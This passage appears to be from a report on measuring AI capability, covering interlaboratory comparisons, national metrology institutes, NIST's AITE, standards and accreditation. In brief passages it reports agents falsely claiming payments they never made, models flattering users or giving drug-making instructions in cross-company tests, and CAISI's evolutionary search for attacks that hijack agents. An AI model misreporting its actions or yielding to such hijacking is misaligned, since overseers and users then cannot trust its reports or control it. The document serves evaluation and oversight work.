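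*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges and human annotators disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin they were stricter. This could mean that the judges behave differently in Mandarin, or that the Mandarin annotators were more lenient than those in other languages. Finding out which would require annotators from two countries to grade the same answers. Australia, Japan and Korea did check Singapore's grades for the English answers.

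The UK institute led the other part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on tasks that involve breaking into practice systems. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings.

Transcripts showed that the agents encountered faults in the test environment, such as missing or incorrect files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so it would be wrong to blame every such failure on the environment, but the faults may have made the success rates too low.

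Even the accounts of the exercise don't fully agree. Seah and colleagues report that raising the temperature hurt the model labelled E and left F unaffected, while UK AISI reports the reverse. Somebody probably swapped the two labels, an ordinary clerical risk when a comparison uses coded names.

### Two institutes build separate pipelines

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercise published by the network after the third. The network has published guidance, and its UK and US members have jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

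The Singapore and Korean institutes, two other members of the network, have run a better comparison between laboratories than any of the three network exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports their tests of three agents on 12 office and customer-service scenarios. The institutes agreed on the scenarios, models, grading criteria and judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. Each institute ran every model ten times on every scenario.

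The table shows how many runs met every correctness criterion on the six scenarios Singapore designed. The last column treats the 60 runs as independent.

| Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software | Size of $E_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 0.2 |
| B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 1.3 |
| C | 30 of 60 | 26 of 60 | 0.4 |

Model B came first in Singapore and last in Korea. Its $E_n$ of 1.3 is probably too low, again because both institutes used the same scenarios. The safety results were much closer, with 60 fully safe runs out of 60 in Singapore and 59 in Korea.

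Baek and colleagues treat the software differences as part of the design, and conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built pipelines. Several differences could matter. Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. Korea also used live versions of some services that Singapore had imitated. Because these differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which of them hurt Model B's performance.

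One difference is easier to trace. On the scenarios that Korea designed, Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs from the results because they hit its step limit. Korea had no such runs. Model C was fully correct in 34 of its 52 remaining runs in Singapore (65%) and in 30 of 60 in Korea (50%). If Singapore had counted Model C's eight excluded runs as failures, its figure would have been 57%, which would have closed about half the gap.

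### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (eWeek, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*). The companies looked for behaviour such as sabotage, flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) reports that they found no serious misalignment, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

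A company has less reason to go easy on a competitor's model than on its own, so these results are useful as outside scrutiny. But each company used its own tests, so the results are not an interlaboratory comparison. If a model flatters users in 10% of conversations on Anthropic's test and 5% on OpenAI's, nobody can calculate a meaningful $E_n$ without first showing that both tests use the same definition of flattery. The companies could have learned more about their methods by also swapping tests. For example, both would run Anthropic's test on the same fixed model, and neither would see the other's result until both had finished.

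### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

A proper proficiency test for AI evaluators would need a coordinator who does not compete in it. The coordinator would publish a full definition of the measurand and set a date by which each laboratory must submit a score, an expanded uncertainty, a description of its method and its complete logs. The coordinator would keep the logs private until after scoring.

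An open model would work well as a comparison item. Every laboratory runs it on its own computers, with a checksum to confirm that the files are identical. This tests the whole process, but the item's assigned value has to come from reference laboratories or from the participants.

The other item is a set of scripted answers. The coordinator writes answers to 500 questions, making exactly 380 of the answers correct, and delivers them through a service that looks like an ordinary model. The coordinator therefore knows that the assigned value is 76.0%, much as a chemist who weighed lead into a bottle knows how much it contains. The answers should include awkward formats, long explanations and wrong answers that sound convincing. They also have to resemble the answers of current models, or the item will lack commutability.

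Suppose the open model has an assigned value of 71.0 ± 1.2%. Four laboratories report results with expanded uncertainties of 1.0 points for the scripted answers and 1.6 for the open model.

| Laboratory | Scripted answers (assigned 76.0%) | Open model (assigned 71.0%) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% ($E_n$ = 0.2) | 70.4% (−0.3) | No sign of a fault |
| 2 | 72.4% (−3.6) | 67.2% (−1.9) | Grader rejects right answers |
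| 3 | 75.8% (−0.2) | 66.0% (−2.5) | Fault in running the model, such as a low token limit |
| 4 | 72.4% (−3.6) | 71.2% (0.1) | Two faults that happen to cancel |

Laboratory 4 would have passed easily if the coordinator had sent only the open model. The laboratory's grader lowers that model's score by rejecting right answers, but something else, perhaps a prompt that departs from the definition, raises it by about as much.

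The coordinator should also publish z-scores, since a laboratory can always lower its $E_n$ by claiming a larger uncertainty. With a target standard deviation of 1.5 points, a scripted-answer score of 72.4% has a z-score of −2.4 whatever uncertainty the laboratory reports. The target should depend on how people use the scores. If buyers are choosing between models that are 2 points apart, scores that differ by 5 points between laboratories are of little help.

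Agents are harder to script because they react to their surroundings. A coordinator could send out saved transcripts with known outcomes, such as one in which an agent reports a payment it never made, and check whether each laboratory's judge detects the false claim. Baek and colleagues found agents making such claims. The coordinator could also distribute a test environment with one file deliberately missing and see which laboratories report the fault.

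After scoring, the laboratories can share their logs and debug together, as the institutes did in 2024. The coordinator should publish the original results next to the corrected ones and run another round with new items. The coordinator should also disguise some items as ordinary commissions, since laboratories tend to take extra care when they know they are being tested.

The participants also need to run the models themselves. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten network members and found that the institutes leading each exercise always ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Both did skilled work on translation and grading, and Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, but nobody has yet compared test runs by either country with anyone else's.

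### What agreement would not show

Laboratories that share a component can share its errors. Singapore and the US got results 0.2 points apart on GSM8K, but they had used the same questions, answer key and eight solved examples. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, all laboratories using it would agree on a score of 97% for a model that answered every question correctly.

In the third exercise, the institutes ran Cybench, one of the two cybersecurity tests, using code built by CAISI in the United States. A fault in that code could have lowered the scores in every laboratory. Singapore and Korea built their own software for the later comparison, but used the same judge model for all the grading. If that model fails to detect a certain kind of leak, both institutes will miss it, except where their staff caught it in the tenth of the runs they reviewed by hand.

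As with reference weights, the best defence against shared errors is to vary the methods as much as the definition of the measurand allows, using harnesses written by different teams, judges from different developers and answer keys checked by separate panels. The results will agree less at first. Scripted answers also help. Their assigned values do not depend on the participants, so the coordinator can detect a grading error even if every laboratory makes it.

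Neither method can detect a poorly chosen measurand. For example, evaluators might measure how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests when the real worry is a determined user who rewrites them.

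## What national measurement institutes have done on AI

A proficiency test for AI evaluators would need a neutral coordinator, and national metrology institutes have long filled that role for physical measurements. Several now have AI programmes. They do research, test AI systems and publish some reference data, but none of the programmes described here has produced a measurement standard for AI capability.

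### Testing AI and using AI to measure

Most of what the institutes publish about AI concerns its use as a measuring tool. At a BIPM workshop in March 2026, a speaker from the instrument maker Fluke described a product that reads dials and numeric displays through a webcam, so that a laboratory could automate calibrations of equipment that can't be connected to a computer. *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)* (Rourke, 2026) summarises the talk, including a complaint that an AI developer may be delighted with a 50% success rate, which a metrologist finds terrible.

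Ordinary metrology can usually handle AI of this kind. Suppose a program uses noisy sensor signals to estimate the flow of gas through a pipe. A laboratory can send a known flow, traceable to the SI, through the pipe and compare it with the program's estimate. No such reference exists for a language model's explanation of a chemical reaction.

VSL, the Dutch institute, sells validation of AI products. According to its *Measurement, AI and data science*, manufacturers can use VSL's reports to show that a product is suitable for accredited measurement laboratories. The service mainly tests AI that works as part of a measuring instrument.

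BIPM's own use of AI has created a need to test it. The committee on traceability in laboratory medicine made its database of reference materials and methods searchable by ChatGPT. Tests during development gave accurate but not always reproducible results, according to the minutes of *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026) of CIPM, the committee that oversees BIPM. One member worried that wrong answers from ChatGPT could damage the database's reputation. The laboratory medicine committee's secretary replied that its own search engine could serve as a check. This is possible because the database already contains the right answers.

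### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has gone furthest in building a test service. On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data in a closed environment. This greatly reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test questions.

AITE began with three tasks for vision-language models, which take text and images as input and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials and the scoring rule for each task.

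| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines two kinds of mistake, missed events and false alarms. NIST has long used one in its tests of speaker recognition. Its usual form is

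$$C = c_{\text{miss}}\,P_{\text{miss}}\,P_{\text{event}} + c_{\text{false}}\,P_{\text{false}}\,(1 - P_{\text{event}})$$

where each $c$ is the cost of a mistake, $P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{false}}$ are the model's error rates, and $P_{\text{event}}$ is how often events are expected to occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of images show an event. Model A misses 20% of events and raises false alarms on 1% of the other images. Model B misses 5% and raises false alarms on 4%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, A has a cost of 0.030 and B has 0.045, so A is better. If a miss costs a hundred times as much, A's cost is 0.210 and B's is 0.090. The costs therefore belong in the definition of the measurand, and a fire brigade that disagrees with the chosen costs needs a different score.

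The number of trials can also be misleading. If only 300 of the 3,000 images show an event, A's miss rate has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 percentage points. With the higher weight for misses, A's result would be 0.21 ± 0.05, and nearly all of that uncertainty would come from the 300 images.

At its launch, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* had results from one model, an open model released in autumn 2025 that NIST listed as "Example Model 1". NIST scheduled the evaluation period for outside models to start in August.

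NIST's road map (2026) describes a much larger programme in four undated phases, ending with hundreds of tasks, fully automated testing, and enough security for sensitive government data. Outside organisations can supply original datasets as well as models. A hospital, for example, could offer scans that it can't publish and learn how leading models perform on them. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so the first tasks won't be a representative sample of what AI can do.

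### Older NIST tests

AITE is the latest in a series of evaluations by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST has organised tests of speech recognition since the 1980s and of text retrieval since 1992. In a typical speech test, NIST sent the same recordings to every participant, who ran their own software and returned transcripts for NIST to score. In its face recognition tests, developers instead send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see.

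Like the face recognition tests, AITE runs on computers that NIST controls, so participants can't correct answers by hand or train on the test data afterwards. All models also go through the same harness, which removes one of the main reasons scores from different laboratories disagree.

NIST says it posts the results of every submitted system, along with the name of the organisation that submitted it. This guards against the kind of selective reporting that affected Chatbot Arena, because readers can see how many versions of a model a company has submitted to AITE. But participation is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can still choose not to take part.

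Hidden data makes claims of traceability harder to assess. Under NIST's own policy, the user of a result has to assess any such claim, but an outsider can't inspect the hidden images or their labels. Under the road map, the models' scores will come with uncertainties, but there is no similar requirement for the labels. NIST could have a second institute relabel a sample in confidence and publish how often the two sets of labels agree.

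### How NIST divides its work

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) describes how it divides its AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs AITE, works mainly on measuring trustworthiness and on technical standards. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, evaluates the most capable American and foreign models. The slides list tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and of dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Agreements with leading AI companies give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. A third part, called Enterprise AI, covers NIST's own use of AI for research and office tasks.

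CAISI has also developed a way to measure how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent. A fixed list of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. CAISI's system therefore uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies attacks and keeps the ones that work best, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. This measure is more useful to defenders, but it depends on the search method. A better search could break the same agent with half the effort, much as a different cone would change a Rockwell hardness number. CAISI can compare models by running the same search on all of them, but a laboratory with its own search would need a common reference to compare its results with CAISI's.

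The centre's name may be changing. NIST still used CAISI in the March slides, but the spelling CAISSI had appeared by November. The new spelling would fit President Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). NIST has also retitled its old topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). This report uses CAISI because the new spelling isn't confirmed as official.

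### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

NPL, the British institute, announced its Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026 and scheduled the official opening for 10 November. The contract notice, Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the contract's value as £10.5 million before tax for the four years from April 2026. That is about £2.6 million a year, or roughly a fifth of BIPM's annual budget.

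The contract calls for research on evaluating AI, especially highly capable systems, and for support to companies that develop AI testing products. To meet its modest performance targets, NPL has to produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events a year, with similar minimums for joint projects and outreach. It could do all of this without issuing a reference dataset or organising a comparison between laboratories.

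NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes aims that are closer to metrology, including methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying uncertainty. Two talks on the programme were about "AI measurement protocols". A protocol would be a sensible first product, because laboratories that follow the same procedure have results they can compare. Rockwell hardness and octane numbers also began with an agreed procedure.

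In the autumn, NPL was still deciding which problems to address first. Its call for evidence, open until 9 October, asked developers, buyers and regulators what they couldn't currently test. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) encourages people to respond and points out that buyers need to know how far a test result applies in their own setting, because the same system may operate with different data and different amounts of human oversight.

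In *Getting the Measure of AI*, the Centre's head, Stacie Hoffmann, proposes five principles, one of which is to shift from measuring models to measuring their effects in the real world. Suppose two hospitals use the same program to find fractures in X-rays. In the first, doctors check every image themselves and the hospital misses 2% of fractures. In the second, busy doctors rely on the program and the hospital misses 6%. Both figures matter more to patients than the program's score on a test set, but each depends on the hospital as well as the program, so a third hospital can't use either to predict its own results. NPL will probably need to measure both the program and its effects, using a repeatable test of the program to show whether a change in outcomes came from the software or the doctors.

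NPL also has some experience of testing AI for a particular use, as it tests facial recognition systems for the police and reports how their performance varies between demographic groups. In these tests the right answer is usually clear, because the testers know who is in each photograph.

### France, Germany, Korea and China

LNE, the French institute, has tested AI systems for clients for more than a decade. In 2021, it also began certifying the processes that companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. A certificate shows that a company's processes meet a set of requirements, such as testing its models on suitable data, but it is not a measurement of the models' ability.

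In 2020, scientists at PTB in Germany and their partners published PTB-XL, one of the better-known reference datasets. It contains nearly 22,000 ten-second heart recordings (ECGs) from almost 19,000 patients, labelled with diagnoses. Researchers use it to train and compare programs that detect heart disease. The voltages in an ECG could be traceable to the SI, but the diagnoses rest on cardiologists' judgement. The data are also public, so a new model's training data may include the recordings recommended for testing.

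PTB, NPL and KRISS, the Korean institute, gave presentations on the role of metrology institutes in AI standards at a summit in March 2025. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, which announced the presentations, Duncan argued that the institutes could trace the data that go into AI systems and work out how uncertainty in the data affects the results. For example, if a program's forecast changes by 2 percentage points for each degree Celsius of error in a thermometer, a thermometer with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C contributes a standard uncertainty of 1 percentage point to the forecast. This works well for AI that processes sensor readings, but a language model answering a typed question uses no sensor that could be calibrated.

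KRISS and NIM, the Chinese institute, also belong to BIPM's forum on metrology and digitalisation. KRISS joined in March 2026 and helps lead the forum's group on sensor networks, while NIM was an early member of the forum's AI group.

### BIPM and the General Conference

BIPM's forum advises CIPM on the digital side of metrology. Much of its work is getting computers to handle measurement data correctly, for example by replacing paper calibration certificates with digital ones. In BIPM's *Metrology in the Digital Age*, AI appears mostly as a user of such data.

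The forum also has a task group on safe and trustworthy AI, led by Martin Koval of the Czech Metrology Institute. According to BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI (FORUM-MD-TG-AI)*, the group's terms of reference date from February 2025. By March 2026, the group had drafted a review of AI regulations around the world, which the forum planned to publish as a white paper. The review may be useful to institutes looking for a role, but it is about law rather than measurement.

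The programme for the forum's workshop that month, BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026), had one session on testing and certifying AI and another on using AI in metrology. According to Rourke's notes on the closing panel, the best reference dataset is one that people fully understand, even if it isn't the cleanest, and it has to stay private so that AI developers can't train on it. AITE follows the advice on privacy. Another point in the notes was that AI will get better at fooling the institutes, so they need to keep people who know how to measure without it.

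The group responsible for the GUM, the guide to measurement uncertainty, held a workshop in November 2025 to learn how it might contribute to work on AI and uncertainty.

The General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member states vote on the future of the system, met in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026. None of the six resolutions listed in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* has AI in its title. The closest is Resolution 3, on the digital transformation of metrology. Its draft encouraged CIPM to advance "digital metrology for artificial intelligence (AI) and complex systems", with the quality of large sensor networks as an example. If this wording survived, the conference encouraged work on AI in general terms. The phrase could also mean supplying AI with better measurement data, and the draft contained no request to define a unit or compare test results.

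### Is there a measurement standard for AI capability?

The institutes' work on measuring AI can be sorted as follows.

| Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Research | CAISI's measure of attack effort; the Centre for AI Measurement |
| Test services | AITE; CAISI's evaluations; NPL's facial recognition tests; LNE's tests; VSL's validation of AI products |
| Reference data | AITE's hidden test sets; PTB-XL |
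| Measurement standards for AI capability | None |

None of these programmes has issued a certified reference for AI capability, offered a calibration service for AI tests or run a key comparison of AI scores. There may be an exception for some narrow task, since the institutes' catalogues have thousands of entries. But the institutes offer AI evaluators no general reference comparable to the mass standards that NPL and PTB use to calibrate a laboratory's best weight.

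AITE's hidden test sets come closest to a reference, but other laboratories can't use them to check their own harnesses. To turn a test set into a reference, NIST would have to state the uncertainty of its labels, keep checking those labels, and let other evaluators test their instruments against the set. NIST could allow this testing without revealing the data by certifying the score of a frozen open model and running each laboratory's harness in the closed environment.

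BIPM's structure is another obstacle. Consultative committees, such as those for mass and for chemistry, normally organize key comparisons, and institutes earn their places on those committees partly by taking part in comparisons. A forum advises and doesn't require its members to take part in comparisons. The exercises that most resemble AI comparisons have come from the separate AI institutes, including CAISI, which is unusual because it is part of a metrology institute.

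The panel at BIPM's workshop expected that large AI companies would not take metrology institutes seriously, and suggested that institutes work with governments on regulation instead of directly with the companies. CAISI's access to unreleased models shows that this expectation is too pessimistic for NIST, though smaller institutes may well have less influence.

Comparisons would also help with a conflict of interest. CAISI's tasks include both comparing American models with Chinese ones and promoting the adoption of American AI abroad, and NPL's new centre is meant to give the UK a competitive advantage. Metrology institutes have always served national industry, but BIPM would detect a national kilogram that was too light when it weighed it against the others. No regular comparison would reveal whether an institute's AI tests favoured its own country's models.

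## Written standards, law and accreditation for AI testing

The national institutes have not produced a measurement standard for AI capability, but governments and standards bodies have written many documents on how to test AI. In English these documents are also called "standards", although they serve a different purpose from measurement standards.

Octane testing needs both a written standard and a reference material. The written standard prescribes the procedure, such as running the engine at 600 revolutions per minute for the research method. The reference material is iso-octane, the fuel whose rating is defined as 100. Nearly all AI standards are documents with no equivalent reference to test against. An evaluator could follow one exactly without discovering that the test harness rejects 4% of correct answers.

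### NIST's drafts

Other guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests of language models. Its voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. NIST released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where CAISI asked for comments by 31 March and wrote that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The text still seems to be a draft, since international guidance from July links to the January version.

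The draft does call for a statement of uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from Princeton University, notes that the draft's statistical advice draws on NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty. The draft names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions. According to the draft, the prompt format and the task environment can also affect a score, but the statistics may not cover them. In the earlier uncertainty budget for a score of 77%, counting only the two named sources would have understated the uncertainty by about a fifth.

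The Princeton group wants NIST to measure reliability separately from success rate. Of two agents that each succeed 70% of the time, one might fail the same 30 tasks out of 100 in every run, while the other fails a different 30 each time. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do that with the second. The group's own study covered 14 models and ran each task five times.

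The group also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of an agent's confidence more than they distort its accuracy. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. If the key wrongly marks ten of those as incorrect, the agent scores 80% and looks overconfident, although its confidence was right. On one customer-service test, nearly every agent's predictability score improved when the group kept only the tasks with verified answers. Running the test more times would not have revealed the errors, because they were in the answer key used as the reference.

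Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. By design, a bank and a hospital could both follow it correctly and end up with unrelated tests. In an undated draft about its AI measurement work, NIST doubts that any single meaningful metric could cover all of AI.

### Measuring uplift

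On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft on measuring how far AI raises people's abilities, which evaluators call uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. (The "SI" in the title has nothing to do with the International System of Units.)

Unlike most benchmarks, an uplift study has a built-in comparison. Researchers give the same task to one group with AI and another with ordinary tools, then subtract one success rate from the other. If the graders are too strict, both rates fall, so part of the error cancels.

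But people are expensive to test. Suppose 20 of 40 people succeed with AI and 12 of 40 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40}} = 10.7\ \text{points}$$

so the expanded uncertainty is 21 points, and the true uplift could be zero. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 184 people in each group.

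The comparison condition can also drift. Search engines now answer many queries with AI, so people limited to internet search have better help than they would have had in 2022. If a study doesn't specify which tools the comparison group used, its measurand is not fully defined.

### The international network's guidance

The network of government AI institutes that ran the joint tests of Llama took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including that uncertainty estimates are "critical for statistical validity" (AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

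*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gave fuller guidance in July. It covers outside evaluators running existing tests with automatic grading, but not agents, uplift studies or the interpretation of results. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, run each question several times, work out beforehand how many questions they need, and report standard errors or intervals. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. Anyone who later wanted to claim traceability would need most of these records.

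Evaluators often adjust a prompt until the model does well, and a score on the questions they used for this will be too high. The guidance therefore suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the test and reporting a score on the remaining 20–30%.

Reporting on only a quarter of the questions could do more harm than good on a small test. For GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, that would leave about 50 and double the standard uncertainty of a 77% score from 3.0 to 6.0 points. Trying a few prompts would probably introduce a smaller bias than that. However, the guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in the tuning set usually matters more. Tuning on 30 questions and reporting on the other 168 would give a standard uncertainty of only 3.2 points.

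Two parts of the guidance come closest to calling for a reference. It tells evaluators to validate a judge model against human grades on a representative sample, which could be the first link in a calibration chain. It also suggests checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap, because a provider may be running the model badly.

That second check is sensible, but a developer's score makes a poor reference. It may come without an uncertainty estimate or a full description of the prompt, and the developer has a reason to want it high. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when a result differs from the developer's will tend to agree with the developer. Testing a frozen reference model whose score was measured by a neutral laboratory would reveal many of the same faults. The guidance doesn't recommend this, or comparing results with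 other laboratories.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects agreed practices to make evaluations easier to compare (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). These practices should help, but the US and Singapore scores for Llama on school maths differed by 6.5 points even though the questions and solved examples were the same.

### ISO and the AI Act

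ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its 2022 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers measuring the performance of classification programs, and its 42119 series covers testing AI systems. Two laboratories that use the same formula for a miss rate will get the same figure from the same labelled images, but they have to obtain the labels themselves.

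*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission uses "accuracy" here to mean a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not the share of right answers. Its example is an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but misses every case. Providers therefore have to choose and justify their metrics, and report accuracy for relevant groups of people as well as overall.

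Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Recital 74, which explains the purpose of this duty, refers to European laws on scales and other measuring instruments.

Laws on weighing scales are far more specific than the AI Act. When an inspector first checks an ordinary shop scale with 5 g divisions, the scale may be off by at most 2.5 g at a load of 1 kg. Lawmakers could set that limit because every inspector has a certified weight to put on the scale. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, partly because the right level depends on the use and partly because inspectors have no equivalent of the certified weight for AI systems.

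Little seems to have come of the duty so far. It has no deadline, and "encourage" could be satisfied by something as small as holding a workshop. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. The Commission's research centre published six reports on AI in October 2025, one of them about safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But these reports concern general-purpose models, which have separate rules in the Act.

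European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-2, which will cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. If the EU adopts it, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Technical reports on computer vision and language tasks are also under way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to leave the hard choices to providers, including how much error to accept. They note that existing international standards on machine-learning evaluation also concentrate on procedure.

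### What accreditation demands

A company that has to prove its system's accuracy may want an outside laboratory to test it, and will then need a way to judge the laboratory's competence. For physical tests, this is usually done through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body examine the laboratory's records, question its staff and watch them carry out tests, then return periodically to check again.

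Compared with the network's guidance, ISO/IEC 17025 asks for more in the areas where AI testing is weakest.

| Subject | The network's guidance | ISO/IEC 17025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | An evaluation that includes every significant contribution |
| References | Human grades for a sample of the judge's work; a rough check against developers' scores | Calibrated equipment, and results traceable to the SI or another suitable reference |
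| Other laboratories | No required comparison | Comparison with other laboratories where available and appropriate |
| Methods | Small trial runs, debugging and reading of transcripts | Formal validation of any method that is new or modified |

The lack of a link to the SI need not prevent accreditation of AI testing. Where such a link is impossible, the standard accepts a clearly described method or an agreed reference, such as marks given by a panel of chemists, provided that suitable comparisons support it. Software testing can also be accredited, and NIST's accreditation programme already covers laboratories that test encryption products.

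A laboratory's accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope. A laboratory accredited to check encryption might also sell AI tests that no assessor has examined. Buyers should therefore check that the scope lists the particular AI test. A useful entry would be narrow, such as "accuracy of open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, by a stated procedure, on the laboratory's own servers".

An accredited laboratory might still measure something its customer doesn't need. Assessors check whether the laboratory can carry out its method competently, and it can do that with an obsolete benchmark. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to warn a customer who asks for an out-of-date method. Such warnings may rarely be needed in metallurgy, but AI testing could require them every few months.

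### A clearinghouse for evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) proposes a US system for accrediting AI auditors. The proposal follows the system for auditing public companies, in which an independent board accredits the auditors and the government oversees the board. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and decide which auditor examines which model. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

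Most outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access or money, and a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Assigning evaluators neutrally would remove much of that pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that AI safety claims now rely "entirely" on tests by the developers or by firms the developers choose, but that is too strong, since CAISI and the UK institute also test leading models.

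It would also make differences between auditors matter more. Suppose one accredited auditor has a harness that scores every model six points too low, as Singapore's first harness did with Llama. If developers can choose their auditor, they will learn to avoid that one. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors, some companies will fail a threshold only because they were assigned that one. Honest auditors can make this kind of error, so independence alone won't prevent it.

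The clearinghouse could detect such errors by sending the same model to two auditors without telling either. It could also require all applicants for accreditation to pass a proficiency test with scripted answers. Opt-in funding is a weaker part of the plan because developers with the most to hide could stay out.

### Is it too early for standards?

One reason to write standards now is to agree on vocabulary. NIST argues in a report on the impact of AI standards that people need common concepts and terms before they can make their evaluation methods work together. "Accuracy" means one thing to a programmer and another in the AI Act, and "calibration" also has two meanings. Late standards also delay regulation. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union,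 2026), mainly because the supporting standards weren't ready. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that without better guidance, companies will satisfy the Act's accuracy rule with superficial tests that compare models with one another and ignore how people will use them.

A standard written today could turn guesses into obligations, because researchers haven't settled some basic questions. NIST lists several, including when to trust a judge model. If a committee had written a standard in 2025, it might well have required evaluators to fix the temperature, a setting that Google declared obsolete in July 2026. It might also have named SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. If the law rewards a particular test, developers also have a strong reason to train for it. Canada's AI safety institute says in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that overly rigid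 approaches "risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation".

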